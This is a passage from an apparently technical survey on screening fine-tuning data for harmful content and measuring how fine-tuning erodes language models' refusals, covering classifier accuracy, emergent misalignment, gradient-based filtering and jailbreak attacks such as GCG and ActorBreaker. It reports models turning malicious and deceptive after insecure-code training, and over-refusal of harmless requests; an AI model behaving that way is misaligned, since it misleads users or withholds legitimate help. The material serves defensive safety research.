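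Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) reached a different result in *OpenThoughts*. They ran more than 1,000 experiments to find the best way to build a reasoning dataset, changing one step at a time. None of the many ways they tried of checking and filtering answers was significantly better than keeping everything. The choice of teacher model mattered more, but teachers' test scores didn't reliably predict the value of their data either: solutions from QwQ-32B trained better models than solutions from DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on some of the target tests.

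In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on long worked solutions. Training only on solutions with wrong final answers lowered its accuracy by just 3.2 points compared with training only on correct ones. Deleting or shuffling the steps in the solutions lowered accuracy much more.

If the harm is proportional to the share of wrong solutions, a model trained on a dataset in which 20% are wrong would lose only about 0.6 points. One training run per condition could easily miss an effect of that size, which may be why filtering seemed not to help in *OpenThoughts*. Gao and colleagues' two-point gain is larger than this estimate suggests, so the harm may depend on the model, the problems or the kind of error.

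Wrong maths solutions can be useful training data because they are rarely wrong throughout. A solution of several thousand tokens may contain a proper setup, a sensible method and checks of the working before one slip spoils the result, and the model learns from all of it. But from a sentence that wrongly names Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital, the model can learn only the error about that question. These experiments therefore don't support skipping checks on factual answers or medical advice, and a maths test wouldn't reveal any false facts the model had learned from unchecked answers.

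## Finding harmful content in fine-tuning data

Tests of maths or general knowledge won't reveal whether a dataset contains instructions for a violent crime. To find such examples, developers have to check the text against a safety policy:

1. Write a policy that lists the categories of harmful content and gives borderline cases for each.
2. Define separate labels for the request and the response.
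3. Run a classifier, a model trained to assign these labels, over the whole dataset.
4. Have people review the flagged examples and a sample of the rest.
5. Decide whether to keep each flagged example, remove it or rewrite its response.

This procedure looks for harmful text, so it can't find harmless-looking examples that weaken a model's refusals.

### Choosing a policy

Published policies share core categories, such as violence, self-harm, hate and crime, but differ in others. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) has 14 categories, including "Controversial Topics, Politics". *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) has 12 core categories, including profanity, and nine narrower ones, including "Unauthorized Advice". A developer who filtered political questions with the first policy, or medical questions with the second, might remove much of the data.

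The policy also has to cover ambiguous cases. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) gave the first Aegis dataset a "Needs Caution" label, which applies to 148 of the 1,199 test examples. They trained two versions of a classifier that differ only in whether they count these examples as unsafe (Defensive) or safe (Permissive).

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) later used both versions to filter a chatbot's conversations. The test used 2,000 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones, all worded like attempts to trick the chatbot.

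| Filter | Harmful requests the chatbot answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% |
| Aegis, Permissive | 32.7% | 3.6% |
| Aegis, Defensive | 12.4% | 16.0% |

The choice between them depends on which error matters more to the developer.

### Labelling the request and the response

Examples 4 and 5 in the constructed set contain the same request for help with a violent crime, but only the response in example 4 complies. A classifier that labels only the request, or the conversation as a whole, could mark both as unsafe. A developer who deleted everything with that label would lose the refusals along with the harmful instructions, and Tülu 3's safety scores fell sharply when it was trained without its safety data.

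Ji and colleagues label each request and response jointly, as "safe" if the response neutralises the risk in the request. This separates example 4 from example 5, but it doesn't identify needless refusals. Rao and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses to tell a user how to kill (stop) a Python process because it won't assist with violence. Both the request and the response are harmless, but training on such examples could make a model less useful. They therefore label refusals separately.

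| Example | Request | Response | Refusal? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a violent crime, instructions given (example 4) | Harmful | Harmful | No | Remove, or rewrite the response |
| Help with a violent crime, refused (example 5) | Harmful | Harmless | Yes | Keep |
| Stopping a computer program, refused | Harmless | Harmless | Yes | Rewrite the response |
| Treating a fever, dangerous dose recommended | Harmless | Harmful | No | Remove, or rewrite the response |

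An experiment with Aegis2.0 shows how much it can matter to label requests and responses separately. Human annotators had labelled whole conversations, so an "unsafe" label could refer to the request, the response or both. For the unsafe conversations, Ghosh and colleagues had three language models vote on whether the response was harmful. They then trained one classifier with these response labels and another with the original conversation labels. On responses from WildGuard's test set, the classifier trained with response labels had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, explained below) of 0.753, compared with 0.511 for the one trained with conversation labels.

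### The labelled datasets

Developers train and compare most open safety classifiers on a few labelled datasets, including BeaverTails, WildGuardMix and the two Aegis sets.

| Dataset | Size | Who labelled it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 99,734 request–response pairs | More than 70 crowdworkers, about 3.3 labels per pair | 81.7% |
| WildGuardMix, training part | 86,759 examples | Mostly language models and existing datasets | GPT-4 matched people on 92% of requests, 82% of responses and 95% of refusal labels |
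| WildGuardMix, test part | 1,725 request–response pairs | Three people per pair | Kappa of 0.55 for requests, 0.50 for responses and 0.72 for refusals |
| Aegis | 26,541 examples | 12 annotators, at least three labels per example | About 74% |
| Aegis2.0 | 34,248 examples | People for conversations, three language models for responses | About 74% |

BeaverTails has 333,963 annotations. This is often given as its number of pairs, but each pair has several annotations. Some of its 81.7% agreement rate is due to chance. About 55% of the labels are "unsafe", so two people labelling at random in that proportion would agree about 51% of the time. If 81.7% is the rate at which two workers agree, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.63.

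The agreement figure and annotation count reported for Aegis2.0 probably describe the earlier round of labelling, not the finished dataset. Ghosh and colleagues repeat both from the first paper (74% agreement and 86,736 annotations) and again state that every example has at least three annotations. But the dataset's 34,248 examples would then need at least 102,744 annotations.

In WildGuardMix, annotators agreed least about whether a response was harmful. This disagreement partly limits a classifier's measured accuracy on responses. Response harm is also the label that matters most for fine-tuning data, because training usually teaches the model to reproduce the response, not the request.

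Some serious categories of harm have few labeled examples. The first Aegis set has 66 annotations for sexual content involving minors and 91 for threats, compared with 2,979 for criminal planning. A classifier can score well on average on such a dataset and still detect the rarest categories poorly.

### How accurate the classifiers are

Recall is the share of harmful examples that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are harmful. A classifier can achieve high precision by flagging only the most obvious cases, so *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, advises reading precision together with recall. Many papers report a single number that combines them:

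$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 and recall for many classifiers but not precision. Precision can be calculated as $P = F_1 R / (2R - F_1)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. The results are approximate because the reported figures are averages over several tests.

| Classifier | Requests: recall | Requests: precision | Responses: recall | Responses: precision |
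|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 63% | 75% | 54% | 83% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 64% | 68% | 53% | 83% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 90% | 68% | 72% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 4B, strict | 95% | 64% | 82% | 80% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 4B, loose | 78% | 90% | 74% | 84% |
| REALGUARD, 8B | 88% | 78% | 83% | 80% |

Meta's Llama Guard models miss nearly half of the harmful responses, and version 4 is no better than version 3. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a middle label for controversial content, which its strict setting counts as unsafe and its loose setting counts as safe. When Qwen3Guard classifies requests, switching between these settings changes recall by 16 points and precision by 26, so a report on a screened dataset should state which setting the developers used.

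These comparisons favour classifiers trained on data from the same sources as the tests. Liu and colleagues trained REALGUARD partly on the training portions of BeaverTails, WildGuardMix and Aegis, and the tests include examples from all three. Meta trained Llama Guard on its own unreleased data and policy.

Other comparisons found that Llama Guard misses many harmful examples. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four safety classifiers on six balanced sets of about 200 items, each from a different existing benchmark. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items. Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

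*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper by the developers of a competing classifier, reports results on three further test sets. Llama Guard 3 missed 38% to 66% of the harmful texts and flagged 1% to 8% of the harmless ones. Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B missed 9% to 33% and flagged 1% to 4%.

A developer whose policy doesn't match any of these classifiers could use OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a policy that the user writes. Its 20-billion-parameter version had an average F1 of 80.9 across six response tests listed in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), compared with 81.4 for WildGuard and 83.6 for Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B. However, the tests use their own labels, so they don't measure how well the model would follow a different policy.

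The choice of test labels can also make a classifier look worse than it is. *CourtGuard* (2026) attributes many disagreements with the BeaverTails labels to the difference between judging the request alone and judging the request and response as a pair. A classifier that marks example 5 as unsafe because of its request would be wrong under the BeaverTails definition, which is based on the pair, but right under a definition based on the request.

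### Tests on fine-tuning data

Most of these results come from tests designed for filtering live conversations, and fine-tuning data can look quite different. The responses in the original BeaverTails release average 61 words and come from Alpaca-7B. A modern fine-tuning dataset may contain solutions several thousand tokens long, in which a harmful passage is only a small part.

*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) mixed harmful and harmless examples into fine-tuning data, used Llama Guard 3 to filter the data for several training methods, and measured how often the trained models gave harmful responses. That rate depends on the training method as well as the filter, so it can't be used to calculate the filter's recall, the share of harmful examples it caught.

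Developers can estimate recall on their own data by planting known harmful examples in it. They might take 100 examples that reviewers have confirmed, edit them to match the dataset's usual format and length, and count how many the classifier flags. If it flags 82, the estimated recall is 82%, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The planted examples should cover every category in the policy, and the developers must remove them before training.

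### When harmful examples are rare

The benchmarks contain a much higher share of harmful examples than most fine-tuning datasets do, which makes precision look better than it will be in practice. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 examples are harmful. A classifier with 90% recall flags 90 of them. If it also flags 2% of the 9,900 harmless examples, it raises 198 false alarms, and only 31% of the 288 flagged examples are harmful.

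In general, if $\pi$ is the share of examples that are harmful, $R$ is recall and $f$ is the false-alarm rate:

$$P = \frac{R\pi}{R\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this formula to the same classifier.

| Harmful examples in 10,000 | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |

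*HaloGuard 2.0* reports a precision of 91.8%, a recall of 90.5% and a false-alarm rate of 4.3% for its request classifier. Those figures imply that about 35% of the test requests were harmful. If only 1% were harmful, precision would fall to about 18% at the same recall and false-alarm rate.

Precision on real data may not fall that far. Benchmark designers often choose harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, while a typical fine-tuning dataset has many maths problems and recipes that are easy to recognise as harmless. The false-alarm rate could therefore be much lower on the whole dataset than on the benchmark, though not on the dataset's medical or security questions.

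The number of flagged examples is also a poor estimate of how many are harmful. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which adjusts a judge's pass rate for its errors, can adjust this count too. With 288 flags, 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate, it correctly gives 100 harmful examples. But if the true false-alarm rate were 2.5%, the same 288 flags would imply only 43. When harmful examples are rare, a small error in estimating the false-alarm rate can change the result by more than half.

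### Deciding how much to flag

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful examples but causes more false alarms. Hu compares classifiers with a cost formula that takes account of how common harmful content is:

$$C = (1-\pi)f + \pi\lambda m$$

Here $m$ is the miss rate, which is 1 minus recall, and $\lambda$ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. In Hu's tests, GPT-4.1 mini had a false-alarm rate of 5.7% and a miss rate of 24.9%, while Gemma-2-9B had rates of 27.2% and 7.5%. For 10,000 examples with 100 harmful ones, this would mean:

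| Classifier | False alarms | Harmful examples missed |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 564 | 25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2,693 | 7 or 8 |

If a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, not screening at all would do the least harm. Screening with GPT-4.1 mini becomes worthwhile when a miss is more than about 7.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and Gemma becomes the better of the two only when a miss is more than about 122 times as bad. In a collection of recipes, catching an insult might not justify that many false alarms, but catching usable instructions for a weapon could.

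A false alarm loses useful data if the program deletes every flagged example, but it takes only a few minutes of a person's time if someone reviews each one first. At two minutes each, reviewing 288 flagged examples would take about 10 hours, compared with more than 330 hours for the full dataset.

Developers should compare classifiers at the false-alarm rate they can tolerate, because overall accuracy can be misleading. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that having a classifier reason before it answers improves accuracy but can reduce recall at critical thresholds.

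### Reviewing what the classifier passed

Reviewing the flagged examples reveals the classifier's false alarms but not the harmful examples it missed. In the example above, 10 harmful examples remain among the 9,712 that the classifier didn't flag. A random sample of 300 unflagged examples has about a 73% chance of containing none of the 10. Finding no harmful examples in such a sample would still be consistent with nearly 1% of the unflagged examples, or almost 100, being harmful.

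A random sample is useful for ruling out a large number of harmful examples that the classifier missed, but inefficient for finding a few. Reviewers can also search by topic for the most serious categories and, if the classifier gives a probability, check the examples just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. Neither method will reliably find harmful examples that score far below the threshold, so developers should keep the random sample as well.

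Reading harmful content can distress reviewers. For the Aegis datasets, Ghosh and colleagues used volunteers, told them beforehand what they might see, and held regular individual meetings to check that they were still comfortable with the work.

### The cost of removing too much

False alarms usually aren't spread evenly across a dataset. Suppose 400 of the 9,900 harmless examples concern medicines, criminal law or computer security, and half of the 198 false alarms are among them. Deleting everything flagged would remove only 2% of the harmless examples, but about 25% of the harmless examples on these topics. The dataset's average quality scores would barely change, and a general knowledge test might not detect the loss.

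A filter that removes too many harmless examples may also teach a model to refuse harmless requests. Suppose a dataset has 40 requests that mention killing. Twenty are harmless, such as how to kill weeds, and have helpful answers. The other 20 are harmful and have refusals. If the filter deletes half of the harmless examples and keeps all the refusals, the share of refusals rises from 50% to 67%. The model could then learn to associate the word "kill" with refusing.

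XSTest is the standard test for whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Some of these requests use figures of speech or words with two meanings, and others ask for definitions or about historical events. XSTest also includes unsafe requests, so a model can't do well by answering everything. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) sorts responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. Keeping partial refusals separate is useful because a model might answer a question about medicine but leave out the dose.

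To measure the effect of screening, a developer could train one model on the screened data and another on the original data with the same number of examples removed at random, using several random seeds for each. If the first model refuses more of XSTest's harmless requests, the screening's choice of examples to remove is probably the cause.

Hu found that even relatively balanced classifiers raised more false alarms on XSTest than on a set of toxic and harmless dialogue. A developer who filters with one of these classifiers might therefore delete the kind of examples that would teach a model not to over-refuse.

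### Removing an example or rewriting its response

Removing a harmful example is simple and ensures that none of its harmful content remains. But it discards the request, which could have been used to show the model how to refuse. In some datasets, such as the medical exchanges that Shi and colleagues partly rewrote, removing every harmful example would delete most of the data.

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), an instruction-tuned model receives each harmful request with an instruction to analyse how and why it is harmful, and its explanation becomes the new response. The researchers remove empty or malformed responses and check samples from each category of harm, rather than assuming the responses are safe. These checks are important because an explanation of why a request is dangerous could include some of the dangerous details.

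For Aegis2.0, Ghosh and colleagues used a wider range of responses. They used Gemma-2-27B to generate 5,200 responses that refuse directly, offer other help, explain the possible consequences, provide educational information or steer the conversation towards a safer topic. This variety may help keep a model from learning one stock refusal for anything that sounds alarming.

False alarms do more damage when a developer rewrites flagged responses than when they remove the flagged examples. Removing all 288 flagged examples loses 198 harmless ones, but automatically replacing every response with a refusal adds 198 refusals of harmless requests to the dataset, more than twice the 90 appropriate refusals. A person should therefore confirm that a request is harmful before anyone replaces its response with a refusal. If only the response is harmful, as with the dangerous dose for a fever, the new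 response should answer the question safely.

Some examples need to be removed regardless of the response. If a request contains someone's private medical records or sexual material involving a child, replacing the response leaves that content in the dataset. If the request is masked during training, the model isn't trained to reproduce it, but anyone who receives the dataset can still read it.

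## Measuring what fine-tuning data does to a model's safety

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, took models that already refused harmful requests and fine-tuned them on harmless-looking public datasets. After training on Alpaca or Dolly, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat gave more harmful responses on average, as summarized in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). Training on openly harmful examples reduced safety more, and ten of them were enough to compromise GPT-3.5 Turbo.

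He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, found that a small part of a harmless dataset can cause much of the damage to a model's safety. They picked 100 harmless examples whose effect on the model's parameters resembled that of harmful examples. Training on these made the model comply with over 70% of harmful requests, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. Many of the selected examples were maths questions, bullet points or lists, much like the bare packing list in the constructed set (example 6).

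### What later work confirmed and limited

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found the same effect in newer models. They fine-tuned three models on school maths problems or database queries, and measured the harmfulness rate, the share of harmful test requests a model answers instead of refusing.

| Model | Before training | Maths, 5 epochs | Maths, 20 epochs | Code, 5 epochs | Code, 20 epochs |
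|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 7.6% | 14.5% | 28.5% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 29.4% | 42.0% | 34.5% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 14.5% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 52.8% |

The rate rose with every additional round of training. The comparison between code and maths doesn't show that a code example does more harm than a maths example, even though code looks worse. The code dataset is at least eight times as large, so five passes through it involve more training than twenty passes through the maths problems.

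How much safety a model loses also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before each request. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, 2024) fine-tuned models without a safety prompt and tested them with one. This greatly reduced the loss and sometimes eliminated it, and the models still improved substantially at the task they were trained for.

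Even the direction of the data's effect on safety depends on the starting model. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) taught the Llama-2-7B base model to follow instructions, once without safety examples and once with about 7,700 of them. They then fine-tuned both versions on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries.

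| Starting model | Before | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety examples | 63.3% | 55.3% | 55.7% |
| With safety examples | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.7% |

Fine-tuning on Alpaca lowered one model's harmfulness rate by 8 points and raised the other's by 29, so whether a dataset is safe to train on depends on the model.

### The before-and-after procedure

1. Choose a model that already refuses most harmful requests. Fix the training recipe, the system prompt and the way the model generates responses.
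2. Before any fine-tuning, give the model a set of harmful requests and record its harmfulness rate.
3. Train several fresh copies on the dataset, each with a different random seed.
4. Train other copies on a control dataset of similar size and length.
5. Give every trained copy the same requests, and use the same grader throughout.
6. Test all the models on ordinary tasks and on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

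The safety effect of dataset $D$ is the change in the harmfulness rate $H$:

$$\Delta(D) = H_D - H_0$$

Here $H_0$ is the rate before training and $H_D$ is the average rate after training on $D$. Suppose the rate is 6% before training, 15% after training on the dataset and 12% after training on the control. Training on the dataset raised the rate by 9 points, but training on the control raised it by 6, so only 3 points are specific to this dataset. A developer needs the 9-point increase to decide whether to release the model, and the 3-point difference to choose between datasets.

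Because the model answers the same requests before and after, the margin of error depends on how many responses changed. Suppose that out of 330 requests, a model answered 20 before training and 50 after. It newly answered $b = 36$ and newly refused $c = 6$. The rise is 9.1 points, with a margin of approximately:

$$\pm\,1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \pm\,3.7 \text{ points}$$

This covers only variation from the choice of requests. Models trained with different seeds can vary more, so the report should also give the spread between training runs.

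The checks on ordinary ability and harmless requests guard against mistaking a low harmfulness rate for success. A model that produces nonsense after training, or refuses everything, would also have a very low rate.

### Harmful requests and graders

HEx-PHI, which Qi and colleagues introduced, has 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. HarmBench has another set of requests and a classifier for identifying harmful responses. Researchers often combine parts of different tests, so a report should name both the requests and the grader. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, used HarmBench's classifier to grade responses to HEx-PHI's requests.

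Results from different tests aren't interchangeable. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, trained five models on harmful examples and scored them on five tests. The average harmful score was 0.85 on HarmBench and 0.83 on HEx-PHI, but only 0.41 on BeaverTails and 0.31 on PROBE-Bench. Someone who tested the original model on HarmBench and the trained one on BeaverTails could miss a large loss of safety.

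Graders make mistakes too, and fine-tuning can change how many. The simplest grader searches for standard refusal phrases and counts any response without one as harmful. Suppose a model refuses 310 of 330 requests before training, always in a standard phrase. After training it refuses 300, but words 30 of those refusals differently. The true rate of harmful responses has risen from 6.1% to 9.1%, but the grader shows a rise to 18.2%. Using the same grader before and after doesn't correct this error, because the model's wording changed. People should therefore check a sample of responses from both the original and the trained model.

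Many studies instead have a judge model score each response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully harmful) and report the average. The three hypothetical models below have the same average score.

| Scores of the responses | Average score | Share scoring 5 | Share scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% score 1, 25% score 5 | 2.0 | 25% | 25% |
| All score 2 | 2.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 50% score 1, 50% score 3 | 2.0 | 0% | 50% |

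One of these models gives fully harmful help a quarter of the time, and the others never do. A rate shows this difference but depends on which scores the researcher counts as harmful. Reporting the share of responses at each score lets readers calculate both.

### SafeTuneBed and the lack of a standard

Researchers have proposed many "defences", training methods meant to preserve a model's refusals during fine-tuning. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), in *SafeTuneBed*, surveyed 24 of them and found that over 60% were each tested on a combination of datasets that no other defence used. Their toolkit supplies a common set of seven datasets, including film reviews, Alpaca and Dolly. Each comes in a clean version and in versions with 5% or 30% harmful examples from BeaverTails. The toolkit measures safety with a refusal-phrase check and a 1–5 judge score.

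Hossain and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. As the share of harmful examples in the training data rose from zero to 30%, the harmfulness rate on one test rose from 13% to over 62%. Scores on MMLU stayed at about 46% throughout, so a developer who ran only ordinary tests would not have noticed the increase in harmfulness.

Lisa, a defence that alternates between training on the user's data and on safety data, did best when 30% of the examples were harmful. But it did worse than plain LoRA on clean data, with harmfulness rates of up to 39% compared with 25% or less. A defence that resists deliberate attacks may therefore be a poor choice for an ordinary dataset.

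SafeTuneBed makes methods easier to compare, but its default settings are less suited to comparing datasets. With plain LoRA, a model trained on the maths data gets 50,000 updates, while one trained on the chat summaries gets 1,000. If the maths data weakened refusals more, the extra training could be the reason.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also produce harmful behaviour that has no obvious connection with the data. Betley and colleagues (2025) found this effect, which they called emergent misalignment, when they trained models on 6,000 coding examples in which the response contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The models then gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively in conversations unrelated to code.

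Control models trained on similar but secure code didn't develop the behaviour, and neither did those trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. These comparisons show that training on code, even insecure code, was not enough to cause it. A safety test limited to coding would have missed the problem, so the harmful requests in a before-and-after test should cover topics far from the training data.

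### Tracing a safety effect to single examples

Training one model for each example would take far too much compute, so researchers compare gradients, as LESS does, but with harmful responses as the target. Training on an example whose gradient is similar to that of the harmful responses should push the model towards harmful behaviour.

He, Xia and Henderson used two sets of reference responses to the same harmful requests, one harmful and the other made up of refusals. Their score for example $z$ is:

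$$s(z) = \langle g(z), g_{\text{harm}}\rangle - \langle g(z), g_{\text{safe}}\rangle$$

The brackets measure how closely two gradients align. Suppose a packing list scores 0.5 against the harmful responses and 0.1 against the refusals, while a long explanation scores 0.6 and 0.5. The explanation is closer to the harmful responses, but the list gets the higher final score (0.4 versus 0.1) because the refusal score is subtracted. Subtracting removes whatever the harmful responses and refusals have in common, such as being written in English.

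Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, made gradient comparison fast enough for a dataset of almost a million examples. For each layer of the model they use, their method compresses the gradient to a grid of 32 by 32 numbers and then approximates the grid with two lists of 32, $u$ and $v$. The similarity of two examples is:

$$s = \sum_{\ell} (u_\ell \cdot u'_\ell)(v_\ell \cdot v'_\ell)$$

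The sum runs over the layers $\ell$, and the primes mark the second example. Each layer needs 64 stored numbers instead of 1,024. The method also computes gradients only for the model's last four blocks of layers. Reddy and colleagues chose four because it worked well in predicting which maths questions a model would newly get right. They didn't choose it on a safety task. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, processing all of Tülu 3 took about an hour on eight H100 processors.

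### AUC and the insecure-code test

Reddy and colleagues first tried the method on emergent misalignment. They collected harmful responses from models already trained on the insecure code, then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples by their similarity to those responses. They report the result as an AUC, short for area under the curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one:

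$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the insecure example scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Ties count as half. If three insecure examples score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three secure ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the insecure example scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. A useless score has an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

| Model computing the gradients | Before insecure-code training | After | After, using the other model's harmful responses |
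|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |

The score of 0.865 shows that gradients can strongly link insecure code to unrelated harmful behaviour. But the link appeared in only one of the two models, and only after that model had been trained on the insecure code. Before training, the score was close to useless for both models. In this experiment, the method helped explain the problem after it occurred but couldn't have warned a developer beforehand. The score of 0.247 means that the method usually ranked secure code above insecure code, which is the wrong way round.

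The high AUC could also have arisen because the model had been trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones, which could by itself make their gradients differ. Scoring both sets against harmless responses from the same model would help to rule this out. If the insecure examples still scored higher, the AUC would be weak evidence about harm.

### Filtering Tülu 3 by gradient

Reddy and colleagues then used the method to filter Tülu 3. They removed the 20% of the data most similar to 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and called the remainder SafeTulu. They trained four models on it, with three seeds each. For comparison, they also tried removing 20% at random, by a judge model's safety grades, or by He, Xia and Henderson's method. They list a single number of training steps, so models trained on the smaller datasets seem to have had as many updates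 as those trained on the full one, unlike in SEAL's comparisons.

The table shows how often an attack called GCG succeeded. GCG adds a string of tokens to each harmful request, choosing the tokens to make the model comply.

| Model | All of Tülu 3 | Random removal | Judge | He, Xia and Henderson | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
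| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu gave the lowest rate for every model. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 22%, is the relative drop in Qwen's rate, from 47.7% to 37.0%. SafeTulu also did best against ActorBreaker, which approaches a harmful request through a series of innocent-looking questions. It beat random removal there by 3 to 6 points, which is only about twice the standard error for each model, but the difference was in the same direction for all four. Models trained on SafeTulu refused harmless requests about as often as those trained on the full dataset, so the improvement didn't come from refusing more in general.

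The comparison with the judge is less convincing. The judge gave each example a whole-number grade from 0 (safe) to 5, and a program broke ties at random. This filter removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of the examples from each of seven subsets as different as maths, code and tables. That would happen if nearly all of these examples got a 0 and the program picked some at random to reach its quota. If so, the judge graded only about 5% of Tülu 3 above 0, and the program picked nearly three-quarters of the removed examples at random.

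Removing less data is a fairer test of the judge. When Reddy and colleagues removed only 5% of the data for Llama 3.2 1B, the attack succeeded 36.3% of the time with the judge's selection and 35.0% with the gradient selection, a difference well within the margin of error. The gap was wider when they removed 20%. When they removed 40% using gradient filtering, the attack succeeded 39.0% of the time, no better than with the full dataset, so removing more data doesn't always make a model safer.

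The results table also has no row for the models before fine-tuning. It shows that training on SafeTulu produced safer models than training on all of Tülu 3, but not whether either dataset made the models less safe than they were before.

### The kinds of data the filter flagged

Reddy and colleagues looked for features that were more common in the removed examples than in the retained ones:

- In NuminaMath, solutions in which a Python program had failed with an error message were 1.71 times as common among the removed examples.
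- In PersonaHub, simple requests to write a Python function were 1.74 times as common, while calculus problems were about half as common.
- In one maths subset, the filter more often removed word problems solved through a chain of simple sums, and kept solutions that set up equations.
- In two multilingual subsets, it removed English examples more often than others.

They suggest that short, direct answers may strengthen a general habit of complying at once, but stress that these patterns are only suggestive. Length alone doesn't explain them, since the removed examples were clearly shorter in only six of the eleven main subsets. The patterns only partly fit He, Xia and Henderson's findings. Maths questions were common among the most damaging examples in that study, whereas this filter removed only 7.9% of NuminaMath and just under 20% of the other two maths subsets.

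More surprisingly, the filter removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets meant to make models safer, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. For example, it removed a one-sentence refusal but kept a refusal that also suggested a legal alternative. Part of SafeTulu's advantage may therefore come from keeping better refusals rather than from removing harmful influences elsewhere. Filtering only the ordinary subsets would show how large that part is.

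### Similarity between safety data and new data

Hsiung and colleagues studied the examples that first taught the model to refuse. They suspected that refusals would be more fragile if this safety data resembled the data used for later fine-tuning. To test this, they compared the model's internal representations of the two datasets and built safety sets from the most similar examples, the least similar, or a random sample. They trained a model on each set, fine-tuned it on a new task and measured its harmfulness rate on HEx-PHI. These are the results with 5,000 safety examples.

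| Model and new task | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

The least similar safety data gave the safest model in all four rows. The largest gap, 10.3 points, is the paper's headline result, but part of it existed before the new task. The 13B models trained on the most similar safety data started at an average of 16.7%, compared with 10.3% for the least similar. Subtracting this initial difference leaves a gap of about 4 points.

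The pattern has exceptions. With 1,000 safety examples and Alpaca as the new task, random safety data did worst on both models. When the new data was openly harmful, the 7B model trained on the 5,000 least similar examples did slightly worse than the one trained on the most similar. The amount of safety data mattered more: using all 7,700 examples brought the 7B model's rate after Alpaca down to 32.3%, lower than with any subset. Outsiders can rarely use this measure, because most developers don't publish their safety data.

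### Ranking the safety examples

Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, rank safety examples by how well the refusals they teach would survive an attack. The method is a form of bilevel selection, with an added simulation of harmful training:

$$\min_{w}\; f\big(\theta^*(w) - \alpha \nabla h(\theta^*(w))\big)$$

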